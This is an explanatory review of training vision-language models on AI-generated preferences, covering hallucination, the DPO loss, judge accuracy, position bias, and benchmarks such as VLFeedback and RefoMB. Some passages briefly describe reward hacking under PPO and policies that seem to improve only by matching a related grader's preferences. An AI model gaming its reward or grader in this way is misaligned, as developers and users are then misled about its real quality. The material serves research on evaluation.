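# AI-generated preference feedback for vision-language models, and how the judge's ability limits it

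## How AI-generated preferences train a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. A user can ask it to describe what is happening in a photograph, or to read a chart or a street sign. Developers commonly build a VLM by joining a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numerical features, to a language model that already writes fluently, then training the combination in stages. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that follow a first stage on large collections of images with text: instruction learning, in which the model imitates good answers to questions, and preference learning, in which it learns from comparisons where one answer counts as better than another.

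The comparisons can come from people or from another AI model, called the judge. AI-generated preferences cost little and can be generated in any quantity. Since 2023, researchers have used them mainly to stop VLMs from describing things that are not in the picture. Their value depends on the judge, which must interpret the same picture and may also get it wrong.

### Hallucination

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a photograph of a motorcycle parked at the side of a road, with nobody on it. When asked "What is the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in the image?", LLaVA, an open VLM from that year, answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with additional supervised training said the rider was a man. Both answers are hallucinations, which are statements that the image contradicts or does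 not support.

In longer answers, false statements appear among true ones. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) quotes a description of an elephant in a sandy area near a wall, which is accurate until it mentions a few chairs that are not in the image. For the study, people corrected such errors in answers to about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%, and the rest concerned attributes, actions and miscellaneous errors. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 VLM, was the most reliable model in the paper's human evaluation, but it still hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers.

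Supervised training can teach a model to hallucinate. Web captions mention things that the picture does not show, and random cropping, a common way to get more training examples from a dataset, can remove an object that the caption still names. Text-only GPT-4 wrote much of the early instruction data from written annotations of images it could not see. Better examples do not necessarily help. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before, and the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The model had learned to give as much detail as GPT-4V without the visual ability to get those details right.

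Training by imitation also provides no way to mark an answer as bad. A preference pair does this by marking one of two answers to the same image and question as better. The worse answer can be one the model actually gives, such as a description that includes a rider who isn't in the image, and training then makes that answer less likely.

### The training loop

The loop starts with a set of images paired with questions. For each pair, the model in training, called the policy, writes several answers. It draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the answers differ, and only some will mention the rider.

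Next the judge scores the answers or compares them two at a time. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a text-only study, describes one way to make the comparison. The judge first explains which of two answers is better, then continues a line that ends in "Preferred Response=". The probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" at that point serve as the label. Judges tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

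A program then turns the verdicts into preference pairs and typically discards ties. A training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The old pairs may then contain mistakes that the updated policy no longer makes. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore runs the whole loop four times, each time on new answers from the latest policy.

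### From human raters to AI judges

The first preference judgments used to train VLMs came from people. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons and produced what they believed to be the first VLM trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They told crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if the two answers were equal in that respect. Long answers are hard to compare. Raters in the *RLHF-V* project often could not agree on how to rank two answers overall when each had merits and flaws, so the project asked for corrections instead.

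Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a model. The name comes from *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, but writers now use it for almost any training on AI-generated preferences, including methods that aren't strictly reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF with RLHF, a question the Anthropic paper had left open. Human evaluators preferred RLAIF summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time and RLHF summaries 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% for RLAIF and 64% for RLHF. In a harmlessness test, 88% of RLAIF answers were harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF.

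The obvious attraction of AI labels was their price. Lee and colleagues estimated 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one. For images, *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.4 cents per sample of four answers, with GPT-4V as the judge. The size of the saving is less clear. The paper's table puts the human price at 50 cents, which would make AI labels 125 times cheaper, but its text puts the AI cost at one forty-fifth of the human cost. The total that Sun and colleagues paid for human labels works out at 30 cents per comparison. AI labels are much cheaper by any of these figures, and the gap remains wide. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a human preference at about a dollar or more and an AI preference at under a cent as of 2026.

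AI feedback costs less than human feedback, so it can cover more prompts. The human corrections in *RLHF-V* cover about 1,400 prompts, whereas VLFeedback has 82,400 instructions and 399,400 preference pairs. Human raters must also be paid again for each new round of the loop. An AI judge can label new answers in every round, so that the pairs reflect the current policy's errors.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge makes the preference data depend on that model's faults. In the notation of a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLAIF replaces the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that an AI proxy prefers it. How the proxy's bias affects later training is an open question. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. Collecting more data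 reduces the effect of noise but does not remove bias. Human raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but if a judge always miscounts people in a crowd, a larger dataset repeats that error more often.

Even in text-only tasks, which are easier to judge, the advantage of AI labels depends on the budget. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared AI and human labels at equal budgets, with human labels at an estimated $1.30 each. AI labels gave better results at small budgets. As the budget grew, human labels caught up on helpfulness but stayed behind on summarization.

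### The DPO loss

Both VLFeedback and RLAIF-V update the policy by direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023). DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that every answer $y$ to an input $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

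Suppose one wants the policy with the highest expected reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The solution of that problem ties the reward to the policy's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\left[\log Z(x)+\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The term $Z(x)$ is awkward to compute, but it depends only on the input and drops out when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains for each answer is a log-ratio, written here as $\rho$:

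$$\rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Fitting the policy to the labels then amounts to minimizing the DPO loss, in which $m$ is the margin between the two answers of a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma(m)\right],\qquad m=\beta\left(\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\right)$$

For a VLM, $x$ is the image together with the question. The judge marked answer $y_w$ as better than answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The policy, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to it. Logarithms are natural.

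In the motorcycle example, with invented probabilities, the reference model gives the true answer, "No one is riding the motorcycle", a probability of 0.02 and the false answer, "The rider is a woman", a probability of 0.04. Partway through training, the policy has reversed these, giving the true answer 0.04 and the false answer 0.02. The log-ratios are then $\log 2=0.693$ for the true answer and $\log 0.5=-0.693$ for the false one. With $\beta=0.1$, the setting in RLAIF-V, the margin $m$ is 0.139 if the judge ranked the true answer higher and −0.139 if it ranked the false answer higher.

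A training step on one pair raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The step scales the gradients of both log-probabilities by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

| | Correctly ordered pair | Wrongly ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Value of m | 0.139 | −0.139 |
| Loss | 0.626 | 0.765 |
| Strength of the push | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| "No one is riding the motorcycle" | becomes more likely | becomes less likely |
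| "The rider is a woman" | becomes less likely | becomes more likely |

DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders against the label. This speeds up learning when the labels are correct. But once the policy has begun to answer correctly, the pairs it orders against the label are the mislabeled ones, so a wrong label affects training slightly more than a right one. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer fits the photograph. The image is part of the input, but the only information about which answer is true comes from the judge's choice of $y_w$.

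The older alternative, which Sun and colleagues used, first trains a separate reward model to give the better answer in each pair the higher score. The policy then writes new answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, shifts it toward those that score well, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. This takes more computation and is less stable, and the policy may learn to produce answers that score highly without being good, a failure known as reward hacking.

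### A judge that has to see

To judge an image description, a model must first work out what the image shows, which is what the policy gets wrong. Judging a summary is easier because the judge can read the original article, and language models handle text best. Sun and colleagues' reward model started from the same kind of supervised VLM as the policy and sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations, so they gave it human-written captions of the images.

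Stronger judges also misread images. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues considered GPT-4V as an evaluator and found that it repeatedly misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. Objects and numbers account for 57.7% of the corrections in *RLHF-V*, so GPT-4V was weak where answers most often needed correcting. Li and colleagues also attribute some of the disagreements between GPT-4V and their human annotators to GPT-4V misreading the image.

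Judges sometimes misread the image, but they also sometimes accept false text about details they can identify correctly. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) paired correct answers with copies in which a visual detail, such as a color or a count, was false. They asked each judge to tell the two apart, and separately asked it the visual question directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM, failed to rank the correct answer higher in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of all cases, it also got the direct question wrong. In the other 16.4%, it answered the direct question correctly but still went along with the false text when judging.

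Larger models are better judges, but they still fall short of humans. According to *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), frontier judges score 10 to 25 points below humans on MMRB2, a benchmark for multimodal judges. MMRB2 also covers image editing, so this figure is only a rough guide to how well such judges check answers about photographs.

Researchers have tried three ways to overcome the limits of a weak judge. The most direct is to use a stronger judge, as VLFeedback did with GPT-4V. This works as long as there is a model that interprets images much more accurately than the model being trained, which developers of the best VLMs cannot count on.

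Another way is to keep the judge and make its task easier. *MJ1* (2026), a paper on multimodal judges, cites evidence that a model that invents objects in a long caption will correctly deny them when asked about them directly. Asking the judge short questions about single claims may therefore catch errors that it misses when it rates a whole answer. This should help most with the second type of error that Park and colleagues measured, where the judge can see the detail but follows the text. Simpler questions will not help if the judge cannot make out the object at all.

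The remaining method produces labels that do not depend on a judge's verdict. If someone takes a correct answer and changes the stated color of a car, the original is already known to be better, so no model has to compare the two. Park and colleagues built training data for judges this way. A model wrote the edits, and an automatic check discarded those that failed to change the intended detail. Such labels are only as good as the original answers, and the planted errors may differ from those a policy makes on its own.

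## How the labels, the judges and the trained models are tested

Papers on AI feedback report how often people accept the judge's labels, how often the judge picks the right answer on a benchmark, and how much the policy improves after training. These results come from different sets of answers, and one can improve without the others, but papers often present all three as evidence that the feedback is good.

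Human agreement is the most direct check on the training data, because people look at the pairs the policy will learn from. But the judge has already selected those pairs. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues formed a pair only when the judge gave two answers different scores, so human checkers never saw the pairs it scored equally. The researchers also counted a label as correct when the checkers found the preferred answer at least as good as the other, so ties counted in the judge's favor. If people see no difference in one pair out of five, labels assigned by coin toss would reach 60% agreement.

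Researchers measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs, so different judges can be compared. However, the answers come from other models, and the policy being trained may make different mistakes.

Developers care about how the policy changes, but that depends on much more than the labels. When Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers in their pairs with answers written by people, the labels became more precise. Yet 25.7% of the trained policy's image descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with 10.1% with the original answers. The researchers suspect that the policy learned superficial differences between human and machine wording.

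### Benchmarks for the policy

Object HalBench tests whether a model names objects that are not in an image when describing it in detail. Its answer-level rate is the share of answers that name at least one such object, and its mention-level rate is the share of all object mentions that are false.

Suppose a model describes four photographs and mentions 5, 6, 4 and 5 objects, of which 0, 1, 2 and 0 are not in the photograph. Two of the four answers mention at least one false object, so the answer-level rate is 50%. Three of the 20 mentions are false, so the mention-level rate is 15%. If the model adds five true objects to the same descriptions, the mention-level rate falls to 12% and the answer-level rate stays at 50%. If it names only the most obvious object in each photograph, both rates will probably fall to zero, but the descriptions will be of little use.

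Object HalBench checks only for common objects, so it does not count a wrong color or position as a hallucination. On this benchmark, the model from *RLHF-V*, which learned from human corrections, had an answer-level hallucination rate of 12.2%, slightly better than GPT-4V's 13.6%. MHumanEval has 146 prompts, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench, and people mark each answer that contains a hallucination. GPT-4V did better on MHumanEval, with a rate of 45.9% compared with 55.5% for the *RLHF-V* model.

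MMHal-Bench consists of 96 short questions about attributes, counts, spatial relations and other details of images. Some of the questions have a false premise. GPT-4 scores each answer by comparing it with a human answer and a list of objects in the image. The benchmark reports the average score and the share of answers with a hallucination. With so few questions, small differences mean little. For example, Silkie, a model trained on GPT-4V's preferences, hallucinated in 32.3% of its answers and GPT-4V in 28.1%, a difference of four answers.

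AMBER is much larger, with more than 15,000 samples. Yu and colleagues used the part where the model judges whether a statement about the image is true, and reported accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall. These answers are easy to mark automatically, but they do not show how a model behaves when it writes freely. POVID, a model trained on pairs built by fixed rules, nearly matched GPT-4V's accuracy on AMBER (82.9% against 83.4%). But on Object HalBench, it mentioned objects that were not in the image in 48.1% of its descriptions, over three times GPT-4V's rate.

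### RefoMB and its written descriptions

Yu and colleagues built RefoMB to grade free-form answers automatically. It has 120 images with three instructions each, for tasks ranging from description to storytelling and mathematical reasoning. A grader compares the tested model's answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction and decides which has fewer hallucinations and which is more helpful overall. The benchmark reports a win rate for each criterion.

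The grader is GPT-4, which receives only text, including a written description of each image. The researchers chose this method because GPT-4V makes errors with objects and counts. To produce the descriptions, GPT-4V described each image in response to six different prompts, and GPT-4 merged the results into a draft. Human annotators then corrected errors and added details over at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students verified each description. The finished descriptions average 706 words.

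To test the grader, the researchers took answers from six models and drew 100 pairs each from RefoMB and MMHal-Bench. A human annotator accepted 96 of the RefoMB verdicts and 85 of the MMHal-Bench verdicts. GPT-4 is the grader in both benchmarks, so RefoMB's fuller descriptions are a plausible reason for the difference. The benchmarks also differ in format, since GPT-4 scores each answer separately in MMHal-Bench. There, 34 of the 100 comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 9 for RefoMB.

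With 100 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for RefoMB is about 90% to 98%. The annotator also judged verdicts GPT-4 had already given, and people may accept a reasonable verdict they would not have reached themselves.

Even a 706-word description omits some details, but the grading prompt tells GPT-4 that the description covers everything in the picture and that anything else a model mentions is a hallucination. The prompt also promises GPT-4 a $100,000 tip for each additional hallucination it finds. A model that correctly mentions a small detail the annotators overlooked could therefore lose points for it.

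The win rates on hallucination and overall need to be read together, because an answer can avoid errors by saying little. On the 99 instructions of the development set, POVID won 44.4% of the comparisons with GPT-4V on hallucination but only 13.6% overall. Results for single skills are too coarse to use, since only three of the 99 instructions test logical reasoning.

### Benchmarks for judges

A judge benchmark is a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is already marked as better. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both trained reward models and tested them on the same three benchmarks.

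VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs on general questions, hallucination and reasoning. Papers report either the accuracy over all pairs or the average of the three category accuracies, and the choice can change the ranking. IXC-2.5-Reward, an open reward model, scores lower than its competitor Skywork-VL Reward over all pairs (65.8% against 73.1%) but higher on the category average (70.0% against 69.0%).

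Multimodal RewardBench also covers knowledge, coding and safety. With 4,711 released pairs, it carries the most weight in any pooled result. DT2IT-MRM reports an overall accuracy of 80.5% across the three benchmarks, but 77% of those pairs come from Multimodal RewardBench.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs, several for each prompt. Ordinary accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge orders correctly, while the stricter Acc+ is the share of prompts for which it orders every pair correctly, including pairs of answers close in quality. A judge that gets each pair right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three pairs right for 73% of three-pair prompts and all six right for 53% of six-pair prompts. GPT-5.2 scored 68.2% on ordinary accuracy and 41.3% on Acc+. The published Acc+ figures are consistent with a total of 46 prompts, in which case a single prompt changes Acc+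 by about two points.

All three benchmarks compare two answers at a time. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Only Judge Once* that this leaves out best-of-N selection, where a judge must find the best of several answers. They built MR²Bench-Image, in which people ranked eight models' answers to each of 240 prompts. The judge sees four of the eight answers and must pick the one people ranked highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

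The table shows the best new results from the main comparisons in these two April 2026 papers. It leaves out reward models trained only for side experiments.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best result | Judge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | All pairs | 83.5% | DT2IT-MRM | DT2IT-MRM team |
| VL-RewardBench | Category average | 82.2% | Reward model based on Molmo2-4B | Yang and colleagues |
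| Multimodal RewardBench | All pairs | 82.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yang and colleagues |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | All pairs | 92.4% | Reward model based on Molmo2-4B | Yang and colleagues |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Acc+ | 78.3% | DT2IT-MRM, Qwen2.5-VL version | DT2IT-MRM team |
| MR²Bench-Image | Best of four | 87.1% | GPT-5 | Yang and colleagues |

Some 2025 results are higher. An ensemble of two BaseReward models reached 84.4% on VL-RewardBench and 80.4% on Acc+. The DT2IT-MRM team disputes BaseReward's VL-RewardBench results because the single model's category scores are inconsistent with its overall score, and the model's weights are not public. The newest commercial judges in the two 2026 papers date from 2025, so the table does not cover later ones.

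Comparisons between papers are also risky because the same judge can get very different scores on the same benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a category average of 49.5% on VL-RewardBench in one of the April papers and 66.7% in the other. InternVL3-8B, another small open VLM, scores 37.7% or 69.4% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, depending on the paper. Random guessing would get 50%, so the 37.7% suggests that the judge systematically preferred the wrong answers or that its output was misread. These differences are far larger than those between the leading judges.

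Human scores, such as those on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), help readers interpret a judge's score, since 80% is close to human performance if people reach 82% but well below it if they reach 95%.

### Swapping the two answers

To measure a judge's position bias, researchers show it each pair in both orders and check whether it picks the same answer both times.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the better answer both times for 60 pairs and the worse answer both times for 10. For the other 30, it picks whichever answer comes first. Its accuracy is 90% if the better answer always comes first, 60% if it always comes second, and about 75% if the order is random. Counting a pair as correct only when the judge picks the better answer in both orders also gives 60%.

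R1-Reward is a judge that writes out its reasoning before it chooses between answers. According to the DT2IT-MRM team, its published evaluation always put the better answer first. When the team ran the judge again, its accuracy fell from the published 82.2% to 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench and from 80.6% to 47.6% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

Position bias may not explain the whole drop. R1-Reward often repeated itself in a loop, and the evaluation program then failed to find a verdict in its output. The new figures therefore don't separate these failures from wrong choices. *You Only Judge Once* still lists R1-Reward's published scores for the three older benchmarks, although R1-Reward reached only 58.8% on MR²Bench-Image, the paper's own benchmark.

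Reward models that score each answer separately cannot favor an answer because of its position. Yang and colleagues' model lacks this protection because it reads all the answers in one sequence, processing each with the earlier ones as context. This design saves computation and lets the model compare answers directly. The researchers shuffled the order during training to discourage position bias, but a swap test is still needed to check whether any remains.

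Swapping the order of the two responses can also improve labels. DT2IT-MRM cleaned existing preference data by having several VLMs judge each disputed pair in both orders. It used the majority of all the verdicts as the label and discarded ties.

### Errors in the benchmark's own labels

If a benchmark marks the wrong answer as better in some pairs, a perfect judge loses points on them. Let $a$ be the judge's true accuracy and $e$ the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

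$$a_{\text{measured}}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

The second term accounts for mislabeled pairs on which the judge makes a mistake and gets credit for it. With 10% wrong labels, a perfect judge scores 90% and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. Label errors therefore lower a perfect judge's score and make judges look more alike, in this case by shrinking a ten-point gap to eight.

Judges' errors are probably not independent of annotators' errors. Both may prefer a confident, detailed answer that contains a small visual error. The shared mistake then counts as a correct judgment, and a judge that notices the error is marked wrong. A score above $1-e$ would suggest that a judge has learned to reproduce the annotators' errors.

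The raw data for MR²Bench-Video, the companion to MR²Bench-Image, included about 94,000 human comparisons of answers to questions about videos. Some of these preferences were inconsistent. They formed cycles, in which people preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking could satisfy all three preferences. Yang and colleagues represented the preferences as arrows between answers in a graph, then removed arrows until no cycles remained. This reduced the number of arrows by 22%, from 57,998 to 45,036.

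Not every removed arrow was a mistake, since people can reasonably disagree about two good answers, but the benchmark uses the cleaned ranking as the correct one. The best judge in the paper picked the top answer out of four in 50.7% of cases. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the judge and how much from close calls among the annotators.

### Whether accurate judges train better policies

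DT2IT-MRM tested three reward models in two experiments. In the first, each reward model picked the best of a policy's four answers on MM-Vet, a test of visual perception and reasoning. In the second, each reward model labeled preference pairs for training LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open VLM, with DPO. The resulting models were tested on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of open-ended questions.

| | IXC-2.5-Reward | Skywork-VL Reward | DT2IT-MRM |
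|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, all pairs | 65.8% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 66.6% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 71.2% | 65.9% | 89.4% |
| MM-Vet gain, best of four from InternVL2.5-8B | +0.8 | +3.4 | +10.2 |
| MM-Vet gain, best of four from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.0 | −2.9 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild gain after DPO | +3.8 | +1.9 | +5.9 |

DT2IT-MRM, the most accurate judge, gave the best result each time, but among the other judges, higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy. Skywork-VL Reward beats IXC-2.5-Reward by more than seven points on the two large benchmarks, yet DPO with IXC-2.5-Reward's labels produced the better policy on all three of the team's tests. IXC-2.5-Reward scores 84.7% on VL-RewardBench's general questions, against 66.0% for Skywork-VL Reward, which might explain its advantage on open-ended tasks. But DT2IT-MRM scores only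 63.0% on those questions and still produced the best policy.

The gain also depends on the model that writes the answers. Selection with DT2IT-MRM raised the MM-Vet score of InternVL2.5-8B by ten points, but that of the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B by less than one. With the other two judges, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse than without selection. Some of this loss may come from sampling the four answers at a high temperature, which makes them more varied but can also make them worse.

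Results from reinforcement learning are similar. The BaseReward paper compares rewards from BaseReward and R1-Reward by using each to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. The paper says that BaseReward was better on every benchmark, but its table shows that it was slightly worse on two of nine measures. On WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation, the win rate rose from 48.4% to 54.0% with BaseReward and to 51.4% with R1-Reward.

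R1-Reward's gain is notable because the judge scored close to chance when the DT2IT-MRM team retested it. One possible reason for the gain is that the BaseReward team ran R1-Reward on all 56 ordered pairs of eight answers. Every answer came first equally often, so a preference for the first position could not favor any of them.

A reward model that judges answers in a subject accurately does not necessarily improve the model it trains in that subject. BaseReward picked the better answer in 82.7% of the mathematics pairs on Multimodal RewardBench, but training with it lowered a model's score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, from 61.8% to 60.9%. Training with a simple rule that rewarded only exact matches with the known answer raised the score from 61.8% to 63.1%, and combining the rule with BaseReward raised it to 64.3%.

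Yang and colleagues compared two ways to build a reward model from Molmo2-4B. With the same training data, the version that reads all answers together averaged 64.8% on six judge benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for the version that scores them separately. When used as the reward in GRPO, joint scoring improved the policy's WildVision win rate by 5.6 points and separate scoring improved it by 1.2. Higher accuracy may not be the only reason for the larger gain, because joint scoring also gave a steadier reward during training.

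Human agreement with the labels is no better at predicting how the trained model will perform. In *RLAIF-V*, human checkers accepted 92.3% of VLFeedback's labels and 90.0% of those from a smaller open judge, but the model trained on VLFeedback hallucinated in 37.9% of its descriptions, compared with 33.0% for the model trained on the smaller judge's labels. The two datasets also contain different answers, so the labels alone may not explain the result.

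Each of these studies compares two to four sources of feedback, which is too few to estimate how many points a policy gains for each point of judge accuracy. They support using a much more accurate judge when one is available, but not choosing one judge over another because it scores a few points higher on a benchmark.

### When similar models write the labels and grade the result

A policy can appear to improve because it has learned to produce answers the grader scores highly, even if those answers are no better. This risk is greatest when the model that labels the training pairs and the model that grades the policy come from the same family, since they may share visual errors and stylistic biases.

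The DT2IT-MRM team built its own training pairs from answers that GPT-5.2 had scored. Two of the three tests the team ran on the policy after DPO, LLaVA-in-the-Wild and MMHal-Bench, were designed to be graded by GPT-4. Some of the policy's improvement on them could therefore reflect preferences shared by OpenAI's models. The team gave GPT-5.2 a reference answer to each question, which reduced the risk of shared factual errors but does not remove preferences in style.

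A benchmark can also include answers written by the judge it tests. GPT-5 scored 87.1% on MR²Bench-Image and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.9%, a gap of 14.2 points, compared with 6.4 points on VL-RewardBench. GPT-5 had written one of the eight answers to every MR²Bench-Image prompt. If people often ranked that answer first, a judge that favors its own style would score well without looking more closely at the image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had answers in the set, so this could explain at most part of the gap.

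A benchmark can also overstate a judge's ability when it comes from the same source as the judge's training data. DT2IT-MRM trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF. The model scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which comes from the same project, but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench.

RefoMB has several such connections. GPT-4V wrote the first drafts of the image descriptions, and every model's answers are compared with its answers. GPT-4 merged the drafts and grades the answers. Any GPT-4V errors that survived human correction would probably help GPT-4V, because its answers may repeat them, and would make it harder for a trained policy to win. It is reassuring that the larger RLAIF-V model still beat GPT-4V on hallucination, both in RefoMB and in MHumanEval, where people did the grading.

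Tests with fixed answers offer another check. Yang and colleagues ran their GRPO-trained policy on 24 multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, and it scored close to the original model. The large gains were in open-ended writing, which the training was meant to improve but where scores depend most on the grader's preferences.

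## VLFeedback: one strong model scores whole answers

The simplest way to get preferences from an AI judge is to show a strong model several complete answers and have it score each one. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) did this in *Silkie*, with GPT-4V as the judge. They called the dataset VLFeedback and the model they trained on it Silkie. The first version of the dataset had 80,258 instructions. In 2024, Li and colleagues added 2,127 instructions designed to provoke harmful answers, bringing the total to 82,385 instructions across about 67,000 images.

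### Instructions and answers

The instructions come from ten existing datasets.

| Kind of instruction | Source datasets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| General conversation, description and reasoning | SVIT, LLaVA | 42,437 |
| Text in images, medical images, decisions in physical environments | LLaVAR, LLaVAMed, PMC-VQA, PCA-EVAL | 22,393 |
| Misleading or difficult questions | LRV, ComVint | 14,741 |
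| Attempts to provoke harmful answers | RTVLM | 2,127 |
| Standard academic tasks | M3IT | 687 |

For each instruction, the researchers collected answers from at least four models picked at random from a pool of twelve. The pool included GPT-4V, Qwen-VL-Chat (the open VLM that they later trained into Silkie) and ten other open models. The average scores GPT-4V gave ranged from 2.35 out of 5 for the weakest model to 4.70 for its own answers. Many pairs therefore combined an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model. These pairs are easier to rank than two answers from the same policy, but their answers also differ more in wording and length.

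### From scores to preference pairs

GPT-4V received the image, the instruction, four answers and the scoring guidelines in a single request, which kept the cost down. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, and gave a reason for each rating. Helpfulness measures whether the answer does what the user asked and adds to their understanding of the image. Visual faithfulness measures whether the answer's statements match the image, from "significantly inaccurate" at 1 to "highly faithful" at 5. The ethics rating covers safety, privacy, fairness and harmful content.

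The researchers averaged the ratings for helpfulness ($s_h$), visual faithfulness ($s_v$) and ethics ($s_e$) to get one score per answer:

$$s=\frac{s_h+s_v+s_e}{3}$$

Four answers make six pairs, and in each pair the answer with the higher score counts as better. The researchers discarded ties. If every instruction had exactly four answers, there would have been 494,310 pairs before ties were removed. The dataset has 399,400, so about 19% of the pairs would have been ties.

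Averaging allows helpfulness to make up for false statements. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics scores 4.33. It beats an answer rated 3, 4 and 5, which scores 4.00, even though GPT-4V found the second answer more faithful. Sun and colleagues' crowdworkers had to put hallucination first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a plain average may not be the best way to combine the ratings. They also suspect that the ratings are not independent, because those for helpfulness and faithfulness have very similar distributions. An answer that seems helpful may get a higher faithfulness rating than it deserves.

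LLaVA-1.5-13B's scores look faulty. Its average was 3.98 in the 2023 paper but 3.06 in the 2024 paper, well below that of the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B. All three of its ratings fell by 21% to 24%, and the new instructions are too few to explain such a drop. If the same fault affected the pairs, some of this model's better answers are mislabeled.

The researchers trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs with DPO for three epochs, which took less than 20 hours on 16 GPUs. The pairs stayed the same throughout, and most of the answers in them came from other models.

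### Agreement with people

For the 2023 paper, three annotators compared the overall quality of the answers in 100 pairs, using the same guidelines as GPT-4V. They agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time on average. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

For that comparison in the 2024 paper, six volunteers in two groups judged 200 random pairs from VLFeedback and 200 from the subset designed to provoke harmful answers.

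| Sample | Human with human | Human with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| General, 200 pairs | 76% | 76% |
| Harmful requests, 200 pairs | 69% | 71% |

GPT-4V agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, although with samples of 200 the agreement rates have a margin of error of about six percentage points. If one answer in each pair is truly better and every rater independently picks it with probability $p$, two raters agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so 76% agreement implies that $p$ is about 0.86. Under these assumptions, GPT-4V is as reliable as a single volunteer, and about one in seven of its labels is wrong.

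The assumption of independence is doubtful, because GPT-4V sometimes made mistakes that no person made. In one pair, the question was whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. All the annotators saw the clock, but GPT-4V missed it. It gave full marks to the answer that there was no such clock and rated the correct answer 1 for faithfulness. DPO on this pair trains the policy to deny what is in the picture. GPT-4V also gave both answers 5 for helpfulness, although they contradict each other.

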